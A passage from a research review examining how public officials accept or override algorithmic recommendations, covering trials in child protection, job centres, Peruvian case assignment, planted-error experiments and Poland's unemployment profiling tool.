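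The paper's abstract says that people and the algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation". The estimates don't establish this, but they give no sign that following the score would have reduced harm further. The evidence on who would have been investigated is stronger, because it requires no assumption about what investigations achieve. Following the score would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic children and children from low-income families than were investigated by staff without the tool.

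### Other child-protection agencies

In Northampton County, the effect of a score depended much more on how high it was. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, but their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, though this is a weaker sign of safety than fewer injuries, because reports depend on who sees the child and decides to call. In Colorado, for example, the tool had no significant effect on later reports, although hospital visits fell.

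Both trials suggest that a score can help staff who remain free to disagree with it, but neither shows whether the disagreements were useful. If supervisors in Northampton County had followed every high score, children might have been even safer, or the county might have removed children from home needlessly.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, ran a trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. According to Grimon and Mills, discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to children. They attribute this to disruption from the pandemic and the way the trial assigned the tool.

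Douglas County assigned the tool to teams by day, so a family could have a score at one meeting and none at the next. If half of the meetings have the tool and a family is reported three times, the chance that the family is never scored is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. After a year or two, few families have never had a score, and most of those few have been reported only once. A trial like this can still show what a team does at a single meeting, but it is poorly suited to measuring injuries a year later. The absence of a detectable effect in Douglas County therefore doesn't contradict the Colorado trial.

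Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large county in the western United States, where a technical fault meant that teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This was not a randomised trial. The abstract describes comparing the gap between mornings and afternoons before and after the tool was introduced, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that impossible. The study therefore mainly compares morning and afternoon meetings held after the tool's introduction in December 2021.

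Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families, with no increase for high-risk ones. The evidence for this is weak. Morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, but the two groups also received different kinds of allegations from different kinds of callers. Teams could choose whether to consult the tool, and those that did investigated more cases than those that didn't (46% against 39%). Only some of the comparisons show fewer investigations.

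The tool shows each score in a colour, from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared cases just below and just above each colour change, where predicted risks were nearly the same. Teams were more likely to investigate cases just above the change from orange to red, which suggests that staff treated red as a recommendation even though the agency had not told them to. Most of the other colour changes made no difference.

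Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate all high-risk cases by default unless the team gives reasons for an override. They argue that the score predicts removals from home better than staff's decisions do. But staff are not trying to predict removals when they decide whether to investigate, and the tool has no data on the allegation they are deciding about. Judging by the Colorado estimates, such a default would probably add little where teams already look at the score.

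### Swiss job centres

A trial provides very little evidence about a tool, or about overriding it, if staff ignore the tool. In a trial that Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) describe in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, software predicted how a jobseeker would fare after each available programme and recommended the best one. A random half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices received these recommendations but could choose any programme. They largely ignored the recommendations, and their clients' employment did not differ from that of the other caseworkers' clients.

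The overrides may have done harm that the trial could not detect. If the caseworkers chose much as they would have without the software, the trial was comparing two groups of people doing much the same thing. Suppose the recommendations changed the choice of programme for 5% of jobseekers, and each change raised the person's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points. Employment would rise by only half a percentage point, and a trial would need hundreds of thousands of jobseekers to detect that reliably. The recommendations that caseworkers ignored might have been as good as the ones they followed, or they might have been useless.

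A later experiment in the canton of Fribourg shows that staff may respond to a tool in ways that a count of overrides would miss. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. After meeting each jobseeker, the caseworker answered questions on topics such as motivation and estimated how long the person would be unemployed. The screen then showed the algorithm's estimate for a random half of each caseworker's clients. The tool recommended no action, so caseworkers had nothing to override.

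The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month with people the algorithm expected to find work quickly. These people left unemployment faster. Caseworkers did not significantly change how often they imposed sanctions, assigned people to programmes or required them to apply for jobs.

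Arni and Körtner argue that caseworkers do this to avoid blame. If a client with a good prediction stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor can no longer attribute it to a difficult case, so caseworkers make sure that easy cases turn out well. They reject the simpler explanation that caseworkers always prefer easy clients, because caseworkers who saw no prediction did not arrange more meetings with people they expected to find work soon. The theory fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly. The canton could have tested it by hiding some of the predictions from supervisors and checking whether the extra meetings disappeared.

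Martínez Cristóbal argued that officials in Spain protect themselves by agreeing with the software. The Fribourg result complicates that view. Caseworkers there could be measured against the prediction, and the safest response for them was to do extra work on the cases where failure would look worst.

The predictions did not change caseworkers' own estimates much, which was probably for the best, since deferring to such a weak tool would have been harmful. The algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' estimates explained 3.3%. The algorithm had performed better on its training data. An agency can't know whether to worry about low or high override rates until it has checked how accurate the tool is in use.

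### Replacing managers in Peru

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which legal analyst gets which case. In the second half of 2023, the agency distributed 1,405 cases against polluters among 95 analysts. An algorithm assigned cases to 56 randomly chosen analysts, and managers could not override it. It was designed to maximise the number of cases completed within each analyst's capacity. Managers assigned cases to the other 39 analysts.

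By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44% of the cases assigned by managers and 38% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjustment for differences among analysts and among cases, the algorithm lowered the completion rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 10.1 points to a rise of 0.1. A test that reshuffles the random assignment gives a p-value of 0.07. Fines and appeals did not differ detectably between the two groups, so there is no sign that analysts finished more of the managers' cases at the expense of quality.

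Ferreira and Cermeño León think the managers did better because they knew their staff. Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm distributed them much more evenly. The loss also came almost entirely from complex cases, where the algorithm lowered the completion rate by about 9.5 points, compared with less than 1 point on simple ones. But this difference is only marginally significant, and another version of the test found no significant difference.

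The trial may overstate how well the managers performed. They had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to, so they could give each assignment more thought, while the algorithm had to draw up lists for 34 analysts whom the agency had not yet hired. The agency also dropped seven analysts' lists from the managers' group before the trial began but only two from the algorithm's, though the two groups remained similar in the characteristics the researchers could observe.

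For some cases, the agency also showed analysts a suggested completion date, which they could ignore. These dates raised the completion rate by about 4 points, though this result is also only marginally significant. The benefit appeared mainly in cases that managers had assigned. The results fit the idea that advice works better when it leaves officials discretion, but a suggested date is more a reminder than a judgement about what to do, and ignoring one is not much like overriding a risk score.

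The Peruvian trial included an algorithm-only group, which the Colorado trial lacked. But it had no group in which managers received the algorithm's list and could change it, so it can't show what overrides would have achieved. Managers who moved only the complex cases might have done better than both groups, or they might have undone the algorithm's better choices, as Swedish caseworkers did.

### What a trial of overrides would need

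To isolate the effect of overrides, an agency would have to compare officials' decisions with the recommendations they rejected. It could show officials each recommendation, record their decision and, only when the two differ, choose at random which one takes effect. If people do better when the official's decision takes effect, the overrides are helping. The tool would have to recommend a definite decision, or the agency would have to set a cutoff in advance, so that nobody could define an override after seeing the results.

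Randomising only the disagreements also makes a small effect easier to detect. Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases, officials override 10% of recommendations, the chance of a bad outcome is about 20%, and each override lowers that chance by 5 percentage points.

| Design | Cases in each group | Expected difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all cases allow overrides, half don't | 5,000 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
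| Only the 1,000 overridden cases are randomised | 500 | 5 points | 2.5 points |

In the first design, random variation could easily hide the benefit, because nine in ten cases would have the same outcome either way. The second design has a reasonable chance of detecting it with the same number of cases. Measuring the effect separately for each direction of override would require more cases.

The researchers would need an outcome they can observe whatever the official decides. Hospital records in Colorado meet this condition, unlike records of what investigators found, because they include children whose families nobody investigated. A person who comes back to the agency should also stay in the same trial group, to avoid the problem in Douglas County.

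Such a trial would often be unacceptable. No agency should close a case at random when a social worker believes the child is in danger, and some decisions are fixed by law. But an agency could investigate a random half of the cases that the tool recommends investigating and staff would close. That would show whether staff were missing children in danger, though some families would be visited unnecessarily. It would not show whether staff are right to investigate cases that the tool does not recommend investigating.

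An agency could also leave every decision with staff but vary how hard it is to override the AI, for example by requiring written reasons for overrides in a random half of cases. Suppose this requirement lowers the override rate from 15% to 10% and does not change decisions in any other way. Any difference in outcomes then comes from the 5% of cases in which staff would have overridden the AI if they had not had to write reasons. Those are probably the overrides they cared about least, so the result would not apply to the rest, but it would help the agency decide whether to keep the requirement.

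Officials who know their override may be cancelled at random might also put less thought into it, so the trial should run long enough to see whether their behaviour changes. Even a perfect trial of this kind covers only the overrides officials make. To find the wrong recommendations that officials accept, the agency would have to ask for their own decision first, as Fribourg asked caseworkers for their own estimates, and follow up the cases in which they changed their minds.

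## Experiments with planted errors

An agency rarely learns how many wrong recommendations its officials accept. Researchers can measure this in experiments by planting errors in the recommendations they give participants and counting how many the participants correct. This avoids the selective labels problem, because the researchers already know the right answers. But the cases are usually invented, and nobody's income or liberty depends on the decision.

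Some of the best-known experiments only partly fit this design, because the advice participants receive conflicts with other evidence but isn't provably wrong. These experiments show which source participants believed, but not whether they were right to believe it.

### Wrong advice about defendants

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) planted AI errors in simulated criminal cases. They asked 150 members of the public in Spain to judge three defendants each. In each case, seven witness statements pointed to the same verdict, two of them less clearly. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants could confirm the rating or change it to high, medium or low. Their screen was modelled on the one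 Catalan staff use for RisCanvi.

A random half of the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own judgement, and the other half gave their own judgement first. Comparing the two sets of judgements shows what the advice did to accuracy:

| | Had not yet seen the AI's rating | Had seen the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participants who judged the case correctly | 66.2% | 36.8% |
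| AI right: participants who judged both cases correctly | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The second row is a stricter measure, because participants had to get two cases right. If their answers to the two cases were independent, they judged about 59% of these cases correctly without the advice and 79% with it. So correct advice raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 29. Two-thirds of the advice was correct, so participants were right in roughly 65% of all cases with advice and 62% without it. The AI alone was right in 67%. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the results show that advice can badly mislead people in some cases without lowering their average accuracy.

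Few participants actually accepted the wrong rating. The published counts show what they chose when the screen asked them to confirm or change it:

| Participant's rating | Saw the AI's rating first | Gave their own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |
| Medium | 35 (46%) | 32 (43%) |
| Same as the AI's wrong rating | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |

Altogether, 125 of the 150 participants overrode the wrong rating, but only 58 of them replaced it with the correct one. The other 67 chose "medium", although all the witness statements pointed the same way. A researcher who counted only overrides would have concluded that participants caught five out of six errors. "Medium" is arguably better than the opposite of the truth, but it is still wrong about an innocent defendant.

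Green left open whether officials would do better if they recorded a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. Doing so may help a little. In this experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right before they saw the AI's rating, and only 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct answer. The group that judged first still did slightly better than the group that saw the rating first (43% against 34%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards.

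Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong in three of the nine, and participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. Wrong advice again moved their judgements away from the evidence. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating gave an average of 18, significantly lower than the average among people who had seen it.

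### Errors that the file does not reveal

The witness statements gave participants a way to notice the AI's mistake, but participants in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) had no information that the algorithm lacked. In autumn 2021, 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, plus an estimate from either a statistical model or another person.

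Sele and Chugunova planted no errors in these estimates but used the students' real results to measure the existing ones, which averaged 15 to 20 percentiles. They randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimates unchanged and let the other 184 adjust them. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs if one of their 20 predictions, chosen at random, was accurate.

The first group could not override the advice, so it served as a comparison group, which most trials in public agencies lack. Its predictions were off by 17.4 percentiles on average, compared with 18.0 for participants who could make adjustments. Human review therefore made the results slightly worse.

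Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, so blind acceptance was not the problem. But they adjusted only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the better estimates. Their adjustments were also smaller for the worst estimates, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail to act as an "emergency brake".

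That describes the result fairly, but these participants had little chance of succeeding. A reasonable estimate is far off for students who do much better or worse than others with similar profiles, and the profiles don't show which students those are. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, had records that the faulty scores left out.

Sele and Chugunova also report automation bias, because participants who made an adjustment changed the model's estimates by about 0.9 percentiles less than they changed another person's. The difference is small, and nothing in the profiles showed that the estimates were wrong, so it could just mean that participants trusted the model slightly more.

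### Passport officers and similar faces

An older experiment, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), tested Australian Passport Office staff on their own work. These staff look for people applying for a second passport under another name. Software compares the applicant's photo with more than a million existing passport photos and displays the eight most similar faces. An officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant.

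White and colleagues used real passport photos and the same software. They put an earlier photo of the applicant into half the lists, while the other half showed only other people. Participants had 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review applications | 24 | 48.1% |
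| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewing officers check about 60 such lists a day at work, but they did no better than untrained people, and those with more years in the job were no more accurate. Among passport staff as a whole, individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues suggest that agencies use tests to choose staff for this work. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* addresses how to select them.

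The specialists did better mainly because they picked the wrong face less often. They were about as likely as the other groups to say that the applicant was absent from a list that contained the applicant's photo. Missing the photo may be the worse mistake for catching fraud, because an officer who picks the wrong face can still send a fraudulent application for closer inspection, while one who sees no match lets it through.

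The software is now more than a decade old, but more accurate software won't necessarily make the officers' task easier. White and colleagues think the task was so hard partly because the software searched a huge database for people who looked alike. A system that is better at finding lookalikes could show officers wrong matches that are even more convincing.

### Advice that contradicts a colleague

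In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed evaluation, while one of the others had a poor evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to follow the score or the evaluation.

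Alon-Barkat and Busuioc told a random half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the other half that consultants had. They ran the experiment three times. The participants in the first two runs were members of the public, who can serve on school boards in the Netherlands. Those in the third were civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies.

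| Date | Participants | Let the lowest scorer go: score from an algorithm | Let the lowest scorer go: score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants ignored the score and let the teacher with the poor evaluation go. The citizens treated algorithms and consultants similarly, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, in the sense of people deferring to algorithms more than to human experts.

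The result is less reassuring about officials' ability to catch errors. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate at predicting teachers' performance. If they had believed this, following the score might have been the better decision, and most overrides would have been harmful. The experiment has no right answer, so it can't show whether participants were properly sceptical or just preferred a written opinion to a number.

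The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For a random half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. This analysis covers only participants of Dutch descent, 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.

| Participants and source of the score | Let the lowest scorer go: Dutch surname | Let the lowest scorer go: Moroccan surname |
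|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across the algorithm's and the consultants' scores combined, citizens followed the score in 12.3% of cases when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively when it fits a stereotype, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. The evidence is thin, because the difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04) and comes mostly from the consultants' scores. With the algorithm, the gap was just one percentage point, with a margin of error of about six points. The gaps for the algorithm and the consultants did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't rule out selective adherence to algorithms,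 but it provides very little direct evidence of it.

Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to let the low scorer go if she had a Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and staff who checked the flagged applications wrongly accused many families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the survey of civil servants began two weeks later.

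A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms trusted the algorithm about as much as they trusted the consultants, which fits the explanation. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that the civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially in a survey by a panel linked to the government. The two explanations are hard to separate without a similar survey from before the scandal. Even if the scandal made officials more careful, the experiment can't show how long that lasted.

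### Advice that confirms what officials think

Officials can also follow advice selectively because of what they have learned on the job. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers were given descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. Interviews with other officers had shown which place most police would choose. For the robbery, it was near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars.

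On a scale from 1 to 7, officers rated their trust in the advice at about 5.3 when it matched this professional view and 4.9 when it did not. The difference is small but statistically significant, and officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues argue that officers who compare advice with their own knowledge can reject a bad recommendation, but will probably miss an error that they would have made themselves. The experiment doesn't measure either effect, because neither place was known to be right.

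For half of the recommendations, the system also gave a reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. The reasons did not significantly change how much officers trusted the advice. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a test of predictive policing with retired police officers and members of the public. Combined text and visual explanations increased the retired officers' trust in the AI but did not improve their decisions.

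The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discrimination by an AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, followed by interviews and workshops. Some participants received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a biased one. The tasks were hiring and lending, so the results may not apply to officials who decide on benefits or child protection.

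The Commission's two summaries of the results are compatible. The EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". The EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were equally likely to follow fair and biased advice, and that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of their own prejudices. For example, suppose professionals favour men by 5 percentage points when they decide alone, and follow 30% of recommendations whether the AI is fair or biased. With an AI that favours men by 20 points, the gap would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points. With a perfectly fair AI, it would be 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. The professionals would ignore most of the advice in both cases, but they would still pass on part of the biased system's discrimination and keep most of their own.

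All of these experiments used scores, ratings, places on a map or lists of faces. None gave benefits caseworkers or other public staff written answers from a language model, so they provide no figures for how such staff perform with correct answers, wrong answers or no answers. Applying their figures to language models would be risky, because a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Selten and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes and another in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice. An experiment could measure the effect on public staff by giving them the same cases with a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer, assigned at random. A government pilot that only asks staff how much time they saved would not measure this effect.

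### Why detection rates may not carry over to daily work

None of the experiments closely resembles an official's ordinary caseload:

| Study | Participants | How often the advice was wrong | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues | Members of the public | One case in three | Nothing, as the defendants were fictional |
| Sele and Chugunova | Mostly students | A quarter of estimates were off by at least 26 percentiles | Up to 15 Swiss francs |
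| White and colleagues | Passport officers, students and members of the public | Half of the lists contained no match | Nothing, as the applications were old |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Citizens, then civil servants | Unknown, but the score always conflicted with an evaluation | Nothing, as the teachers were fictional |
| Selten and colleagues | Police officers | Unknown, as there was no right answer | Nothing, as the crimes were fictional |
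| Gaudeul and colleagues | Human-resources and banking professionals | Some participants received biased advice | – |

Researchers make errors common in experiments so that they have enough to measure, but errors may be much rarer at work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. An officer who reviews 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, whereas half the lists in the test contained a matching face.

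Even if officials behaved exactly as they do in an experiment, overrides would have a different effect when errors are rare. Suppose officials override 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, in 1,000 cases with two options:

| Wrong recommendations | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 70 | 250 |
| 100 | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| 20 | 8 | 98 | 110 |

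The same officials remove a sixth of the errors in the first row but increase them more than fivefold in the last. An agency can therefore make little use of a detection rate from an experiment unless it also knows how often participants override correct advice and how often its own tool is wrong.

Officials probably won't behave the same way, though. People who rarely see an error tend to become worse at spotting one. White and colleagues cite laboratory research on photo-ID checks, in which people detected impostors less well when only 10% of the photos failed to match. They warn that passport officers may do substantially worse at work than they did in the test. But officials who learn that a tool is usually right may also override fewer correct recommendations, so the last row may exaggerate the harm.

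Heavy caseloads are likely to make detection worse. The passport officers' test lasted about forty minutes, but people become considerably worse at noticing that two faces don't match over a single long session and under time pressure, according to research summarised in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. An official with a full queue may also have no time to open the records that would expose an error.

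Familiarity with a tool could also matter. In the Dutch school experiments, participants made one decision with a tool they had never used. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the best evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable systems every day. They expect that officials might defer more as they gain experience with tools that perform well.

Officials doing real work should have some advantages over participants in experiments. They know their field, can often ask questions or look up records, and have more reason to care about the result than someone filling in an online survey. A field experiment, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), suggests that experienced staff can be hard to sway. The researchers built two models that predicted applicants' chances of admission to a selective American university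 in the 2021–22 cycle. The models were similarly accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to get in when officers saw the more favourable of the two scores, so an unluckily low score probably did little harm. But this does not show that the officers could recognise a wrong score, because the result would have been the same if they had paid little attention to any score. The university had introduced the scores to help officers decide which applications to read first, and never used them to accept or reject anyone.

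White and colleagues suggest measuring detection at work by inserting known matches into the lists that officers check every day. Other agencies could do the same with test cases that contain a wrong recommendation, as long as they withdrew each case before anyone acted on it. Test cases would have to be infrequent to keep errors as rare as they really are, so collecting enough results would take a long time. If one list in every 400 contained a test case, an officer who checks 60 lists a day would see about 33 test cases in a year of 220 working days. That would leave a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on the officer's own detection rate. A team of 24 would see nearly 800 test cases, which would reduce the margin for the team's rate to about 3.5 points.

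## Interviews and meeting transcripts: why staff accept or reject a recommendation

Interviews with officials and recordings of their meetings can show how managers, backlogs and face-to-face contact with applicants affect the decision to accept or override a recommendation. Participants in experiments don't face these pressures. Interviews and recordings are good evidence of officials' motives, although officials may not know or admit all of them. They can't reliably show whether an override was right, because that depends on facts that usually emerge later, if at all.

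### The Polish profiling tool

The most detailed research of this kind concerns Polish job centres, which had the lowest override rate in the earlier comparison of agencies. From 2014 to 2019, they used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) reconstruct how the software worked, partly from documents that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, won in court.

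The software used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, came from the job centre's records. A caseworker obtained the other 16 in an interview, choosing each answer from a list that the unemployed person could not see. The software gave points for the answers and added them up on two scales, distance from the labour market and readiness to work. The two totals determined the profile.

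| Profile | "Employment potential" | What the person could get | Share of unemployed people, 2015 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | Mainly help with finding vacancies, and other programmes only in justified cases | About 2% |
| II | Medium | The widest choice, including careers advice, training, work experience and subsidised jobs | 63% to 68% |
| III | Low | A few special programmes, which many job centres did not offer | 29% to 35% |

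A person in profile III therefore lost access to most of the help that job centres provided. The rules allowed no appeal against a profile, so the main protection against a wrong one was the caseworker's power to change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the caseworker had to type a justification and saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change.

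In the first six months, in 2014, caseworkers changed 0.58% of profiles, according to a labour ministry report that Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues cite. The figure of just under 1 in 100 probably comes from this. About half of the caseworkers never changed a profile, and nearly a third of job centres recorded no changes.

Overrides probably became more common later. In November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage them, for example by adding a list of standard justifications to the software. In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one caseworker in each of 190 job centres. Of these, 18% said they always changed a profile that seemed wrong, 40% usually did, 9% did so half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% never changed it.

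These answers are hard to square with the 2014 override rate of 0.58%. If "usually" means three times in four, so that caseworkers who "usually left it alone" changed it one time in four, caseworkers changed about 59% of the profiles they doubted. They would then have doubted only about 1% of all profiles in 2014. That seems too low, because 80% of job centres told a government evaluation that the system should change, as AlgorithmWatch reports. Caseworkers may have exaggerated how often they intervened, or overrides may have risen a lot by 2019. Caseworkers may also have dealt with some doubtful profiles in ways the system did not count.

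### Time, blame and extra work

According to AlgorithmWatch, caseworkers rarely overrode the tool, mainly because they lacked time to consider each decision, and also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add that the justification for a change took time to write and that the ministry could check it.

Caseworkers were under severe time pressure. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every caseworker. That December, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. If typing a justification took two minutes, an override would have made the average interview almost 40% longer.

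Caseworkers could also save themselves work by leaving somebody in profile III. At one job centre, they saw people in this profile as rarely as twice a year, and people in profile II as often as once a week. A caseworker there said that not having to look after people in profile III was "a big plus" because it gave her more time for those she could help. Moving someone to profile II would have added to her work, even if the software had let her do it with one click.

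The ministry's handbook gave caseworkers a rather narrow reason for overrides, advising that they could change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. A caseworker who followed this advice would have been looking for dishonest applicants rather than faults in the tool.

### Changing the answers instead

Like the Catalan prison staff, Polish caseworkers entered the answers that the software scored, so they could change the result without overriding it. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take a job, had 22 possible answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although unemployed people often mentioned both.

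For a homeless person, some of the caseworkers whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed chose the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition". Others kept asking until they found a problem on the list, such as poor health. One approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III, whatever score the software produced. A caseworker could openly override the software or choose answers that led to the profile she wanted.

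Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that Polish caseworkers were critical of the tool but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. Changed answers probably explain part of the low override rate in Poland, though nobody knows how much, whereas for the Catalan prisons they were only a possible explanation.

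Workarounds do not necessarily correct errors. A caseworker who puts every homeless person in profile III may be right that they are far from finding a job, but she also cuts them off from most of the available help. If she had overridden the recommendation instead, she would at least have left a written reason that somebody could challenge.

### Four groups of factors

Research on human oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking, such as automation bias. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that this research has neglected the circumstances in which officials work. She uses the Polish tool to identify four groups of factors that affect oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The other research on the job centres suggests an example of each.

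| Factors | Example from the Polish job centres |
|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry wanted uniform decisions but also gave caseworkers the final say |
| Organisation | The average caseworker was responsible for 234 people |
| Professionalism | Some caseworkers explained the questions and used their own judgement, while others might simply read them out |
| Technology | The software demanded a justification and warned that it registered changes |

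Each problem needs a different remedy. A course on automation bias will not do much for a caseworker who already thinks the profile is wrong but has five minutes per interview and a supervisor to worry about. No longer requiring a typed justification might help her, but it would make no difference to a colleague who thinks that questioning the software is not part of the job.

Interviews can't show how much each factor matters, because all the factors affected the same people at the same time. The ministry could have isolated the effort of writing a reason by introducing its standard justifications in some job centres first, similar to the test suggested earlier for the Spanish police report.

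### Why rare overrides did not show that the tool worked

The ministry treated caseworkers' acceptance of the profiles as evidence that they were accurate. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, it argued in one report that the tool did its job because staff had not opposed the profiles en masse. But in another report, the ministry acknowledged that caseworkers avoided changing profiles, so the lack of opposition was weak evidence of approval.

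There were also good reasons to doubt the tool. Most profiling tools in job centres predict how long a person will be out of work, and an agency can later check whether the prediction was right. The Polish tool was supposed to measure a hidden trait, employment potential, as an intelligence test measures intelligence. The statistical model behind such tests assumes that the trait causes the answers. That is reasonable for a maths test, because mathematical ability helps a pupil solve the problems, but employment potential can't cause a person's age or sex.

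The developers then set the points to get a high Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how closely the answers on a scale go together. This had little to do with anyone's chances of finding a job. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7, but the developers accepted 0.6. They changed the points until alpha for the readiness scale rose from 0.395 to more than 0.7. Alpha for the scale measuring distance from the labour market was still below 0.6 in December 2014, though a simulation predicted 0.661 after further changes.

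A scale can have a high alpha and still be a poor guide to who needs help. For example, people with little education are also less likely to speak a foreign language, so giving more points for both can raise alpha even if few local employers care about languages. The final scoring gave 7 points for speaking no foreign language, but only 5 for being over 50 and 2 for having been unemployed for one to two years.

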